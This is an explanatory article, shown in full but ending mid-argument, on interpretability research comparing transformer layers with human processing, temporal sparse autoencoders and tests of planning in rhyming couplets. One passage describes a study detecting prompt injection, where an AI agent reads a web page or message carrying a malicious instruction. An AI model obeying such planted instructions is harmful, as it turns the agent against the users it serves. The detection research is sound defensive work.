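In *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) asked people and three Llama 2 models for the capitals of 11 countries and 31 US states. They chose places whose capital is not the largest city, so that a wrong answer comes to mind easily. The capital of Illinois, for example, is Springfield, but many people think of Chicago.

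The team gave the models the text "The capital of Illinois is" and applied the logit lens at every layer. They tracked the uncertainty of the prediction, the probability and rank of the correct answer, and its lead over the tempting one:

D(l) = log p_l(Springfield) − log p_l(Chicago)

where p_l is the probability according to the lens at layer l. They also measured how strongly each layer's own addition to the hidden state boosted the correct answer relative to the wrong one.

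Suppose D is 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 over five layers for one question and −1, −2, −1, 2, 3 for another. Both end with the same lead for the correct answer, but in the second question the wrong answer leads for the first three layers, with an area of 4 below zero. The largest rise also comes later in the second question, between layers 3 and 4 instead of layers 1 and 2. The process measures are areas like this one and the depths at which such rises occur.

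To find out whether they matter, a researcher fits two regressions to the human data and compares them:

human measure ~ output measures

human measure ~ output measures + one process measure

Hu and colleagues' baseline statistical model included four output measures from the last layer, with all their interactions, and allowed for differences between participants. They then checked whether adding a process measure improved the fit enough to justify the extra term.

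In the first experiment, 56 people typed their answers while the computer logged every keystroke. Process measures based on the correct answer's rank best predicted whether people were right, with test statistics of 43.5 and 40.1. Measures of the contest between the two cities better predicted how often people pressed backspace, and the best were the depth at which D rose most (20.5) and the depth of the strongest boost (21.5). These statistics indicate how clearly a measure improves the fit, not how much of the variation in human behaviour it explains.

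In the second experiment, 41 people saw both cities and chose between them. Hu and colleagues expected measures of the contest to matter more in this task, and they did, for both accuracy (25.3 and 23.2) and response time (13.0). This successful prediction is better evidence than the improvements in fit alone, because there is no obvious reason for a general measure of difficulty to work better in one task than in the other.

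The team also used recordings of 108 people moving a computer mouse to classify animals, such as deciding whether a whale is a mammal or a fish. The process measures most improved predictions of response time and of when the mouse accelerated most. The Decoder's *Transformer models show surprising parallels to human thinking, study finds* summarises two further studies, in which confidence added up over the layers best predicted people's accuracy and speed on logic puzzles, and uncertainty added up over the layers best predicted their accuracy and speed in recognising objects in distorted images.

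### When the wrong answer leads

In the capitals task, the intermediate layers of all three Llama 2 models favoured the tempting but wrong city, and later layers boosted the correct one. Hu and colleagues compare this to theories of reasoning in which people first think of an intuitive answer and then correct it. The wrong answer competed much less in the animal task, where 13 of the 19 animals were typical members of their category, such as salmon.

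The version presented at the NeurIPS conference, *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, extends the work to 20 open models and six domains. The models range from GPT-2, with 12 layers, to Llama 3.1 405B, with 126, and include two vision transformers. The main result was again that the models seemed to favour the competing wrong answer at first where one would expect people to feel conflict. Larger models did not always behave more like people. One of the six domains, gender stereotypes about professions, had no human data, so its results can show conflict inside the models but can't show whether the timing matches that of people.

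An early lead for "Chicago" does not necessarily mean that the model was considering it as the answer. The logit lens favours some words regardless of the question, and Chicago is a common word. The probability and rank measures also use only the first token of each answer, which may be a fragment such as "Spring". In the larger study, the tuned lens predicted the human data about as well as the logit lens, so a fault in one particular lens is less likely to explain the fits.

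The model may also retrieve Chicago only as a fact about Illinois, just as it may retrieve basketball at the name "Jordan" before the prompt mentions a sport. Ablating Chicago in the intermediate layers could separate these possibilities. If Chicago competes with Springfield, the correct answer, then Springfield should take the lead earlier, but if Chicago is only an association, the curve for Springfield should stay the same.

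### Layers and the timing of brain responses

Brain recordings show what happens between a question and a person's response. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like*, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) found that earlier layers correspond more closely to how long a reader's eyes rest on a word, a fast measure. Later layers correspond more closely to slower measures such as the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

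Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, looked for such an order within single brain areas. Nine people with epilepsy, who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons, listened to a 30-minute podcast. The team ran the transcript through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and reduced each hidden state to 50 numbers. For every electrode and layer, they trained a linear regression to predict the brain signal at 161 moments, from two seconds before each word began to two seconds after. They tested the regressions on words left out of training and noted when each layer predicted the signal best.

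If deeper layers match later activity, this moment should come later as depth increases. The table shows the rank correlation between layer and best moment, where 1 means the best moment comes later with every successive layer and 0 means it has no consistent trend with depth. Words that GPT-2 XL ranked first are shown separately from words outside its top five.

| Brain area | Electrodes | Words predicted | Words not predicted |
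|---|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the auditory cortex | 28 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

In the temporal pole, layer 1 best matched brain activity about 100 milliseconds before the word. The best match shifted later across the layers, to about 400 milliseconds after the word at layer 48. Goldstein and colleagues also found this order with Llama 2. An *Author Correction* (2026) replaced wrongly drawn plots of these areas but left the results unchanged.

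A simpler explanation for the order could be that it follows the order of the words in the podcast, without any similarity in how the brain and the model process a single word. The team took each word's hidden states from the position of the previous word, so that the model, like the listeners, had not yet received the new word. At that position, the early layers mainly represent the previous word, and the late layers represent the model's guess at the new one. The brain also responds to the previous word before the new one.

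To test this, Goldstein and colleagues replaced the 46 intermediate layers with mixtures of the first and last layers in gradually changing proportions. The real layers produced a significantly stronger order. This rules out a straight-line mixture as the explanation, but the network could still move from one word to the next unevenly, with some parts of the hidden state changing before others.

Words that the model failed to predict provide another test, because the late layers then mostly represent wrong guesses. If the order of layers depends on the next word, it should disappear for these words. It did in the anterior superior temporal gyrus, but it stayed just as strong in the inferior frontal gyrus. The evidence that the order reflects more than a shift from one word to the next is therefore strongest in the inferior frontal gyrus, which also had the most electrodes.

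The correlations also look more precise than they are. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, and each reading of the brain signal is averaged across a 200-millisecond window, so the 48 layers provide far fewer than 48 independent observations. The team's shuffling test treated the layers as interchangeable and gave p < 0.02 even for the middle superior temporal gyrus, where the team saw no clear order. But a separate analysis that allowed for differences between electrodes and patients supported the overall effect.

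*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) made a larger comparison, between 17 language models and brain recordings from people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. Deeper layers again tended to match later brain responses, but only when the models were large enough and had a long enough context. This held for both transformers and recurrent networks, so the order evidently doesn't depend on the transformer's design.

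Results about where in the brain a layer fits best are less consistent. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared language models with brain scans of 112 people who had heard *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Different layers predicted activity in nearly the same brain areas. Fixed word vectors, which ignore context, often predicted brain activity about as well as the models' hidden states. Yang and colleagues suggest that much of the match comes from information about word meanings that every layer preserves.

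Their result doesn't contradict the timing studies, because the scanner took one image every two seconds, which is too slow to detect a shift of half a second. But the result weakens the idea that successive layers correspond to successive brain areas, and it means that a high match at one layer gives little evidence of what that layer computes.

### Can depth stand in for time?

A more ambitious comparison involves the global neuronal workspace, a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop. According to this theory, most processing in the brain is unconscious and specialised, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a limited workspace that makes it available to all the other processes. The theory predicts that about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus, activity either suddenly amplifies itself and spreads through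 the brain, which is called ignition, or dies away. A stimulus at the threshold of perception sometimes triggers ignition and sometimes does not.

Anthropic's team used the Jacobian lens to look for a similar workspace in Claude. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) suggest that the depth of the layers could mimic the workspace's dynamics in time. They point out that the layers carry out serial computations such as mental arithmetic. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown anything like ignition. Anthropic then ran further analyses using ambiguous evidence. Claude's early layers represented the ambiguity, but in later layers the workspace quickly switched to an all-or-none representation of one possibility.

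A quick switch is compatible with both ignition and ordinary processing. A model that has to produce one word must eventually favour one reading, as Gemma2-9B did with "bank". The method of measurement can also make a gradual change look like a quick switch. Suppose the second word's score minus the first's rises steadily from −5 to 5 over 11 layers. When the scores are converted into probabilities, the second word's probability rises from 27% to 73% within two layers.

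Dehaene and Naccache propose a stricter test. The researcher shows a multimodal model an image at many levels of contrast and checks whether the workspace switches on at a threshold while earlier layers respond gradually. At the threshold, repeated runs should split into two groups, one with the workspace on and one with it off. A forward pass on the same input gives the same hidden states apart from rounding, so the researcher would have to add variation, such as different visual noise in each run.

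Their main reservation is that a forward pass has no autonomous recurrent activity. In the brain, loops between areas keep a selected representation active after the stimulus has gone. The brain is also active without any stimulus, whereas a transformer only reacts to input. Even persistence through the late layers is weak evidence of ignition, because information in the hidden state remains by default until a later layer cancels it.

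Dehaene and Naccache mention two points that narrow this gap. First, they cite Jacobs and colleagues, among others, for the suggestion that successive layers are equivalent to a recurrent network, though that study tested vision transformers, not Claude. Second, a model reads its own output when it writes the next token, which creates a real loop across token positions.

This loop suggests another way to test for a workspace. In people, linking two stimuli separated by a second or two seems to require consciousness, whereas linking overlapping stimuli does not. For Claude, the Anthropic team devised word sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of distracting words in between, so that token position stands in for time. In preliminary results, ablating the workspace impaired Claude's completions across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.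 The analogy is loose, because attention can read the first word directly however far back it is, while a person has to keep the first stimulus in mind.

### From a better fit to a shared process

The same questions can be hard for people and models for different reasons. Most people carry the one when they add 36 and 59, which takes them longer than adding 30 and 50. A model may reach the answer to 36 + 59 at a deeper layer than the answer to 30 + 50 because it combines several parallel routes or because the sum appeared less often in its training data. The depth of its answer would then predict human response times even though the model doesn't carry a one.

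Adding the final output to the regression doesn't remove this problem. In some of Hu and colleagues' tasks, the correct answer ranked first in the final output for every question, so its final rank couldn't distinguish easy questions from hard ones, although its rank in the middle layers still could. A process measure may therefore improve the fit because it measures difficulty more sensitively, even if the order of the model's steps is unrelated to human thought. The larger study also used readings from the middle layer as a baseline, which is a stronger test of whether the whole curve matters.

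The small number of questions is another weakness. In the first capitals experiment, 56 people answered 42 questions, giving up to 2,352 answers, but each process measure had only 42 values. The regression allowed for differences between people but not for peculiarities of individual places. If a popular song has made one capital well known, for instance, all 56 participants benefit, and the analysis treats this as up to 56 separate pieces of evidence. The test statistics then understate the uncertainty. A better analysis would add a term for each place and check the predictions on places not used to fit the regression.

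Having many layers and measures to choose from increases the risk of chance findings. Hu and colleagues corrected for all 1,010 comparisons in their first version. Goldstein and colleagues selected their electrodes with fixed word vectors instead of GPT-2 XL, so that the selection would not favour the result they were looking for. Such precautions become more important as the number of options grows. *The Mind's Transformer* extracts 13 intermediate states from every layer of 21 language models. A model with 48 layers would have 624 such states, and testing each at 161 moments would require more than 100,000 comparisons per electrode.

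Conclusions about architecture have held up especially poorly. *Human Sentence Processing* (2020) found that transformers predicted reading times and brain activity better than recurrent networks did, and presented this as evidence against the view that people process sentences recurrently. In 2024, James Michaelov and colleagues reported that recurrent models could match transformers on such data. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a recurrent design may resemble a language area better, because the brain's sequence unfolds over time within the same area.

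*Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026), a review, calls for causal interventions to establish how far the correspondence goes. For the capitals task, researchers could briefly show people the word "Chicago" before the question, and strengthen the "Chicago" direction in the model's intermediate layers. If answers compete in a similar way in both, people should take longer to respond and Springfield should become the model's top answer at a later layer, and both delays should be largest for the same places. As a control, researchers could repeat the test with a city in another state whose name is equally common. If that city causes the same delays, they come from general interference rather than competition between two plausible answers.

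## Measuring what persists and what changes across a text

To measure what persists and what changes across a text, researchers compare a language model's hidden states at successive tokens in the same layer. The text's topic may stay decodable from these states for hundreds of tokens, whereas the part of speech changes at almost every word.

Each token position has its own hidden state, so for a topic to persist, the model must represent it again at each position. If "plant biology" can be decoded at 50 consecutive tokens, the model has computed a representation of it 50 times.

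### Sparse autoencoders

Most of this research uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a short list of active features. For the hidden state h(t) at token t, an SAE computes

f(t) = σ(W_e h(t) + b_e)

ĥ(t) = W_d f(t) + b_d

The encoder W_e calculates how active each feature is, and σ sets most of these values to zero. Each column of the decoder W_d is one feature's direction. The SAE rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the directions of the active features. Training minimises the average over all tokens of

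‖h(t) − ĥ(t)‖² + β R(f(t))

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. R is the sparsity penalty, often the sum of all the activations, and β sets its weight. Some SAEs instead keep only the K largest activations. A typical SAE for Gemma-2-2B reconstructs the 2,304 numbers of a hidden state from about 20 of its 16,384 features. The SAE learns its features without labels, so researchers label each one afterwards from the texts that activate it.

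Shuffling the tokens would not change this loss, because each token contributes a separate term. An SAE can still find a feature for the topic, since the hidden state contains context, but the loss doesn't reward it for using the same feature at neighbouring tokens. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) blame this for the many features that respond to superficial patterns, such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence.

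Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, make the underlying assumption explicit. Minimising the loss is equivalent to finding the most probable activations, given the hidden states and a prior, which is an assumption about the activations before one sees any data. For a text of T tokens, the prior is

P(f(1), …, f(T)) = P(f(1)) × … × P(f(T))

with the same distribution P at every position. It therefore implies that features at different tokens are independent and that a hidden state late in a text needs about as many features as an early one.

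The independence is only a starting assumption, and the activations can still be correlated. The limit on the number of features is stricter. Lubana and colleagues prove that if hidden states near some point vary in more independent directions than the number of features the SAE can use at once, an accurate SAE must switch between different sets of features for neighbouring states. A feature that turns on and off from token to token may therefore reflect this limit rather than a change in the model.

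### How much a hidden state shares with earlier ones

Lubana and colleagues compared these assumptions with hidden states from Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They approximated the state at one token with the closest weighted sum of earlier states. With 500 earlier tokens, such sums accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Even 500 random vectors would account for 22% in Gemma, whose states have 2,304 dimensions (500 / 2,304). The calculation also uses the current state to choose the weights, so the 80% doesn't show that the state could have been predicted from earlier ones.

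The similarity between states 5 to 20 tokens apart also changed along the text. The sequence is therefore non-stationary, meaning its statistics depend on position, whereas the prior assumes they do not.

To estimate how many features a state needs, the team collected the states at one position from many texts and calculated an effective number of dimensions:

d = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the states' total squared length along each of their principal directions. If the states spread evenly over k directions, d equals k. d rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text.

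They conclude that later states contain more concepts, but d measures how much states vary across texts. Suppose each state contained a single feature, and the texts used 10 different features at position 5 and 100 at position 300. Then d would rise from 10 to 100, even though each state still contained only one feature. Texts with similar openings become less alike as they continue, which could explain part of the observed rise in d.

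### Separating the predictable part from the new part

Temporal Feature Analysis, the method that Lubana and colleagues propose, splits each hidden state in two:

h(t) ≈ D p(t) + D n(t)

p(t) = attention from h(t) to h(1), …, h(t−1)

n(t) = σ(Dᵀ(h(t) − D p(t)))

The columns of D are feature directions. A trained attention step blends the features of earlier states into p(t), the predictable part. An ordinary SAE step then describes what is left over as n(t), the novel part. Training minimises the average of

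‖h(t) − D(p(t) + n(t))‖² + β R(n(t))

so only the novel part has to be sparse. "Predictable" is a slightly misleading name, because the attention step uses h(t) itself to decide which earlier states to blend. It means that the method can assemble this part from the past.

On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance in Gemma's hidden states, as much as the best standard SAE. A version with only the predictable part explained 40%. The method and the standard SAE differ in size, however, because p(t) may use any number of features. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) put the attention step at about a billion weights and found the method less accurate than their own at an equal budget.

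The predictable and novel parts change at different speeds. Lubana and colleagues separated slow from fast changes in the hidden states for short stories and compared each with the features. A score of 1 means that the changes and the features have the same pattern of similarities between tokens. The predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow changes and 0.18 with the fast ones, while the novel part scored 0.19 and 0.75. Standard SAEs scored 0.35–0.37 and 0.54, so they also mostly followed the fast changes.

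In 50 stories written by GPT-5, the predictable part was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. But tokens from the same event are also closer together, so any blend of recent states would show some of this pattern. Comparing same-event and different-event pairs that are the same distance apart would show whether events matter beyond distance.

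The test on misleading sentences is also ambiguous. In "The old man the boat", the word "man" is a verb, but the reader realises this only at "the boat". In the predictable part, the subject and verb were about as similar in such sentences as in clear versions like "The sailors man the boat", while the features of standard SAEs varied a lot. Lubana and colleagues take this stability as a sign that the predictable part reflects the correct reading, but a slowly changing average that ignored grammar would be just as stable.

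A better test used an arrangement the model could not have learned in training. The researchers placed nine unrelated words on a 3 × 3 grid and gave the model a 500-token random walk between neighbouring words. The model began to predict neighbours on the grid, and a plot of the predictable part showed the grid's layout. When the researchers replaced the representation at the last token with that of another word, the predictions shifted to the other word's neighbours for four of the nine words. Changing the novel part also shifted the predictions for two of these four, but changing standard SAE features had essentially no such effect.

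The division between the two parts depends partly on training, because they compete to account for the same hidden state. In Llama, the novel part often dominated until Lubana and colleagues changed the sparsity rule. At a layer 81% of the way through the model, the predictable part never became dominant. The team suggests that late layers discard context that the next word doesn't require, but the competition during training could produce the same result.

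### Rewarding features for staying active

Temporal SAEs keep the ordinary encoder and decoder but change the training. Bhalla and colleagues reserve 20% of the features as high-level ones, which have to reconstruct the hidden state as well as they can on their own. The other 80% help with the remaining error. An additional contrastive loss applies only to the high-level features:

L = −average over i of log [ exp(s(z_i(t), z_i(t−1))) / Σ_j exp(s(z_i(t), z_j(t−1))) ]

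Here z_i(t) contains the high-level activations at token t of text i, s is the cosine similarity, and the sum runs over all the texts in a training batch. A second term makes the same comparison in the other direction, from t−1 to t. The loss is small when a token's high-level features resemble those at the previous token of the same text more than they resemble those in other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, features that never changed could satisfy the objective.

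Bhalla and colleagues tested whether the features follow the content by joining a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, a Wikipedia article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. They ran the combined text through Gemma-2-2B and plotted the eight most active features. Different Temporal SAE features switched on and off at the boundaries between texts and stayed fairly steady within each one. The top features of standard SAEs flickered or remained active throughout. After training, a Temporal SAE processes each hidden state separately, so it has no memory that could smooth these curves.

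Some features stayed active in a later, unrelated text. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model may retain the earlier context, which is plausible because attention can still read it. But the features might also be responding to something in the new text. Running the new text alone would show which, since features that reflect the earlier text should then be inactive.

The consistency reduces reconstruction quality only slightly. For Pythia-160M, the explained variance was 0.94, compared with 0.95 for two kinds of standard SAE. For Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.75, compared with 0.75 and 0.76. When Luo and colleagues trained their own versions, the gap for Gemma was slightly larger, at 0.70 compared with 0.72 and 0.73. Explained variance can also be high despite serious errors. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a few huge activations can place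 up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. An SAE can then explain 99.96% of the total variance and still miss 33% of the variance in all other directions.

Two later papers question whether smoothness between neighbouring tokens is the right objective. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) says that features for concepts often activate at scattered positions, so it trains SAEs on the average hidden state of a whole passage. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) points out that a Temporal SAE must still reproduce the state at every token, which favours superficial features.

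### What a smoothness score measures

Take six tokens from two spliced sentences, "Roses need rain" and "banks lend money". One feature responds to the topic of plants and another to verbs:

| | Roses | need | rain | banks | lend | money | Average change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants (slow) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Verb (fast) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

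The plant feature changes once, by 5, so its average change over the five steps is 5 / 5 = 1. The verb feature changes four times, by a total of 20, so its average is 20 / 5 = 4. A lower score means a smoother feature.

Bhalla and colleagues instead divide each change by the distance the hidden state moves at that step, then take the largest result. If the hidden state moves by 10 at every step, both features score 0.5. The measure therefore penalises a feature for switching once at the boundary between two texts, even though a topic feature should switch there. It also makes weak features look smooth. If the verb feature had values of 0.5 instead of 5, it would score 0.05.

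Autocorrelation avoids both problems. It compares each value's deviation from the feature's average with the deviation at the next token. The result is 0.5 for the plant feature and −0.58 for the verb feature, whatever the scale of the values. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this measure for features across video frames.

On their own measure, Bhalla and colleagues report scores of 0.10 for high-level features in Gemma and 0.15 for low-level ones. All the features together scored 0.13, while standard SAEs scored 0.13 and 0.14. The training objective seems to have separated slow-changing features from fast-changing ones more than it made features smoother overall. In Pythia, the original scores were 0.09 for high-level features and 0.17 for low-level ones, but Luo and colleagues' own training run gave the opposite order, with scores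 of 0.18 and 0.11.

### Discovered or imposed?

A method trained to find smooth features will find them. Even random noise becomes smooth if one averages it over time. Suppose a feature's state keeps 90% of its previous value at each token and adds 10% of a new random number. Neighbouring values will then have a correlation of 0.9, although the input contains no structure at all. Four controls can help separate structure in the model from structure that the method adds:

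| Control | Result if the method imposes the structure | Temporal Feature Analysis | Temporal SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled token order | The features are just as smooth | Only for measurements on the hidden states | Not reported |
| Untrained network | The same features appear | Not reported | Not reported |
| Held-out task | The features predict no more than those of a standard SAE | Events, sentence structure, word grid | Subject, source text, part of speech |
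| Intervention | Changing a feature has no matching effect | Worked for four of nine words on the grid | Steering with 30 features |

How tokens should be shuffled depends on the claim being tested. Shuffling tokens within a text preserves its topic, so a topic feature can survive, but also mixing tokens from different texts should remove the topic. In a variation on Pythia similar to shuffling within a text, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one up to 25 positions earlier instead of the previous token. The high-level features remained equally smooth, and probes identified the subject almost as well. Probes for the source text improved by 0.11, and those for the part of speech got worse by 0.10. Exact order therefore matters little for the subject features, and the choice of training pairs partly determines what the features contain.

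An untrained transformer is a useful control because its attention already mixes earlier tokens into later states, which could make some features smooth before the model has learned anything. On held-out tasks, probes using Temporal SAE features identify the subject and source of a text better than probes using standard SAE features, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech, though such probes need the usual controls. Temporal SAEs should also be compared with a simple moving average over a standard SAE's features. In the video study, averaging after training also reduced flicker, but only the contrastive training improved both the features' consistency and their usefulness to a probe.

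Luo and colleagues avoid the circularity by first looking for persistence in standard SAEs, whose training doesn't reward it. They measure how far the hidden state extends along a feature's direction and define persistence after τ tokens as

R(τ) = (m(τ) − m̄) / (m(0) − m̄)

where m(0) is the average extent when the feature activates, m(τ) the average τ tokens later, and m̄ the average over all tokens. If these are 5, 3 and 1, half of the increase remains. As a control, the researchers joined sentences from different documents, which kept the grammar within sentences but broke up the wider context. Persistence faded more slowly in the real documents. Earlier activations also helped reconstruct later hidden states, but only when they came from the same document.

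Their own method, the Persistent SAE, then learns a separate rate of forgetting for each feature:

s_j(t) = λ_j s_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

Here a_j(t) is the new activation of feature j, s_j(t) is its running state, and λ_j lies between 0 and 0.999. Reconstruction alone determines λ_j, so a feature becomes slow only if its past activations help reconstruct later hidden states. Most features were fast, and a small group were slow. Luo and colleagues picked the slowest features without using labels, and a probe on these features identified the current subject nearly as well as a probe on features chosen for that purpose.

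The running state makes leakage inevitable, because a feature with a high λ_j stays active after its cause is gone. This matters for Luo and colleagues' test on prompt injection, in which an AI agent reads a web page or message containing a malicious instruction. They ran records of such cases through Gemma-2-2B and trained a probe at the end of the suspicious text. The slow features still gave a usable signal up to 350 tokens later, when standard SAE features had fallen towards chance. But a running average carries past information forward by design, so this doesn't show that Gemma itself retained the information.

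To test whether Gemma uses these slow features, Luo and colleagues asked it whether an injection had occurred and pushed its hidden state along directions taken from them. This changed Gemma's answer more than directions from standard SAEs did, but the researchers acknowledge that the result shows nothing about the agent that originally read the instruction. Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma with 30 features and found that high-level ones changed the topic while keeping the text coherent over a wider range of strengths. Under strong steering with a feature for medical case reports, Gemma still wrote about a patient, whereas the corresponding standard SAE feature made it repeat digits. Steering shows that a feature can change the topic, but testing whether the model relies on it to stay on topic would require removing it and checking whether the text drifts.

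## Testing whether a model plans words before it writes them

A model's hidden state contains information about text it has already read, such as the topic, and may also contain information about a word it has yet to write, such as the rhyme at the end of a line of verse. If the model uses this information to choose the words that lead up to the rhyme, it is planning. Readers can't tell from the finished poem whether the model planned, because a model that chooses the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line can write an equally good poem.

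### What counts as planning

Researchers can often decode a later word even when the model has no plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, but counting in twos requires no planning.

Hanna and Ameisen also had models continue a children's story with a sentence introducing a new animal. In Llama 3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal with a score of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect) at nearly every layer. They then replaced the hidden states at that token, in all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, the other animal appeared in fewer than 10% of the stories. The probe could predict the animal from information at that token, but the model's choice hardly depended on that information.

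To show that a model plans a later word, a researcher therefore needs three findings:

1. A hidden state at an earlier position represents the word, or a property of it such as its sound.
2. Changing this representation changes the word.
3. The same change alters the words in between, so that they lead up to the new word.

Hanna and Ameisen call it forward planning when a model's representation of a later word causes it to write that word, and backward planning when the representation also affects the words in between. Requiring both excludes sentences like "The capital of Texas is Austin". The model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the model has only retrieved the answer early. A model that improvises instead of planning fits each word to the text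 so far and chooses the rhyme only when the line is about to end.

A model can also compute information that helps with later words without representing any particular one. In 2024, Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine distinguished two ways this can happen. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help with the next word but will help with a later one. With breadcrumbs, the information that helps with the next word also happens to help later. To tell the two apart, they trained models without letting errors on later words adjust the computation at earlier positions. A model trained this way can't learn to pre-cache, but it can still leave breadcrumbs. Ordinary training produced clear pre-caching on an artificial task that required it. On natural text, ordinary training had only a small advantage over the restricted kind, which suggested mostly breadcrumbs, with more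 pre-caching in larger models. Neither is planning in the sense used here, because the stored information need not influence the words in between.

### The first evidence from couplets

Rhyming couplets are a good test because researchers know roughly where the planned word will appear and what it should sound like. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

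Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", dropping the comparison with a starving animal. When the team inserted "green", which neither rhymes nor fits the story, the model ended the line with "green".

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports similar evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A coordinate swap that replaced the rhyme "fight" with "light" also changed an earlier word in the line from "coming" to "morning", which goes better with "light".

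These examples are persuasive, but there are few of them, and outside researchers can't repeat them on Claude. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add that transcoders of the kind used for Haiku take days to train even for a modest-sized model. They and others have therefore developed simpler tests for open models.

### How to run the test

1. Write pairs of first lines that mean nearly the same but end in different sounds, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear".
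2. Let the model complete many couplets, and train a probe to predict the rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. Compare this probe with probes at later positions and on ordinary prose.
3. Replace the hidden state at the line break after "fright" with the one from after "fear", one layer at a time. Count how often the second line now rhymes with "fear".
4. Check whether the words in between have changed, and whether they make the new rhyme more likely than the original words did.
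5. Repeat the replacement with a state from an unrelated sentence, to see whether any disturbance has the same effect.

The choice of position matters because, in the early layers, the hidden state at the last word of the first line mainly contains that word. Replacing "fright" with "fear" there is almost the same as editing the prompt. An improvising model would then also rhyme with "fear", because it would attend to the end of the first line when it produced the rhyme. The line break has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme at the line break must have come from earlier words.

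Even at the line break, the model may have stored only the sound "-ight" and not yet chosen between "night" and "light". If replacing the stored sound there changes the rhyme, the model uses that sound. Testing whether it also prepares for the rhyme requires examining the words between the line break and the rhyme.

### Where the rhyme information is

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran the probe and the replacement on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights. In ordinary text, a probe for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The probes did much better in couplets, where the rhyme came an average of about eight tokens after the line break. They were most accurate at the last word of the first line and at the line break, and less accurate at the first words of the second line.

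The line break's advantage over the first written word was greater in larger models. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion weights to 0.38 at 27 billion. Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion weights showed no clear difference between the two, but the largest model in each family did.

A replacement at the line break, however, changed the rhyme in only one model. The table shows how often the second line took on the other rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the hidden states at all layers:

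| Model | Replacement at the last word | Replacement at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, replacing the state at the last word made the model produce the other rhyme up to about layer 30. After that, replacing the state at the line break had this effect instead, with a peak success rate of 63% at layer 33. When Ma and Rui inserted states from an unrelated sentence at the last word, the model almost never produced the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the state at the line break contained information about the rhyme, but the output didn't depend on it.

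Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads. An attention head is a unit within an attention layer that has its own pattern of reading from earlier tokens. Three of the five read almost exclusively from the last word when the model processed the line break. Changing only what the five heads carried from the last word to the line break produced the other rhyme in 57% of cases. This was about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state at the best layer. Changing randomly chosen heads instead had no effect.

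The exact percentages are uncertain because the experiment used only five pairs of first lines, and success at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. But the pairs use near-synonyms, such as "grief" and "pain", so a change of subject can't easily explain the new rhyme.

Maar and colleagues' results seem to contradict these findings. They report implicit planning, meaning planning in the hidden states rather than in the text, in all 23 models they tested, which had between 1 and 32 billion weights. For each model, they averaged the difference between the hidden states for two rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and added it to the hidden states at whichever layer and position worked best.

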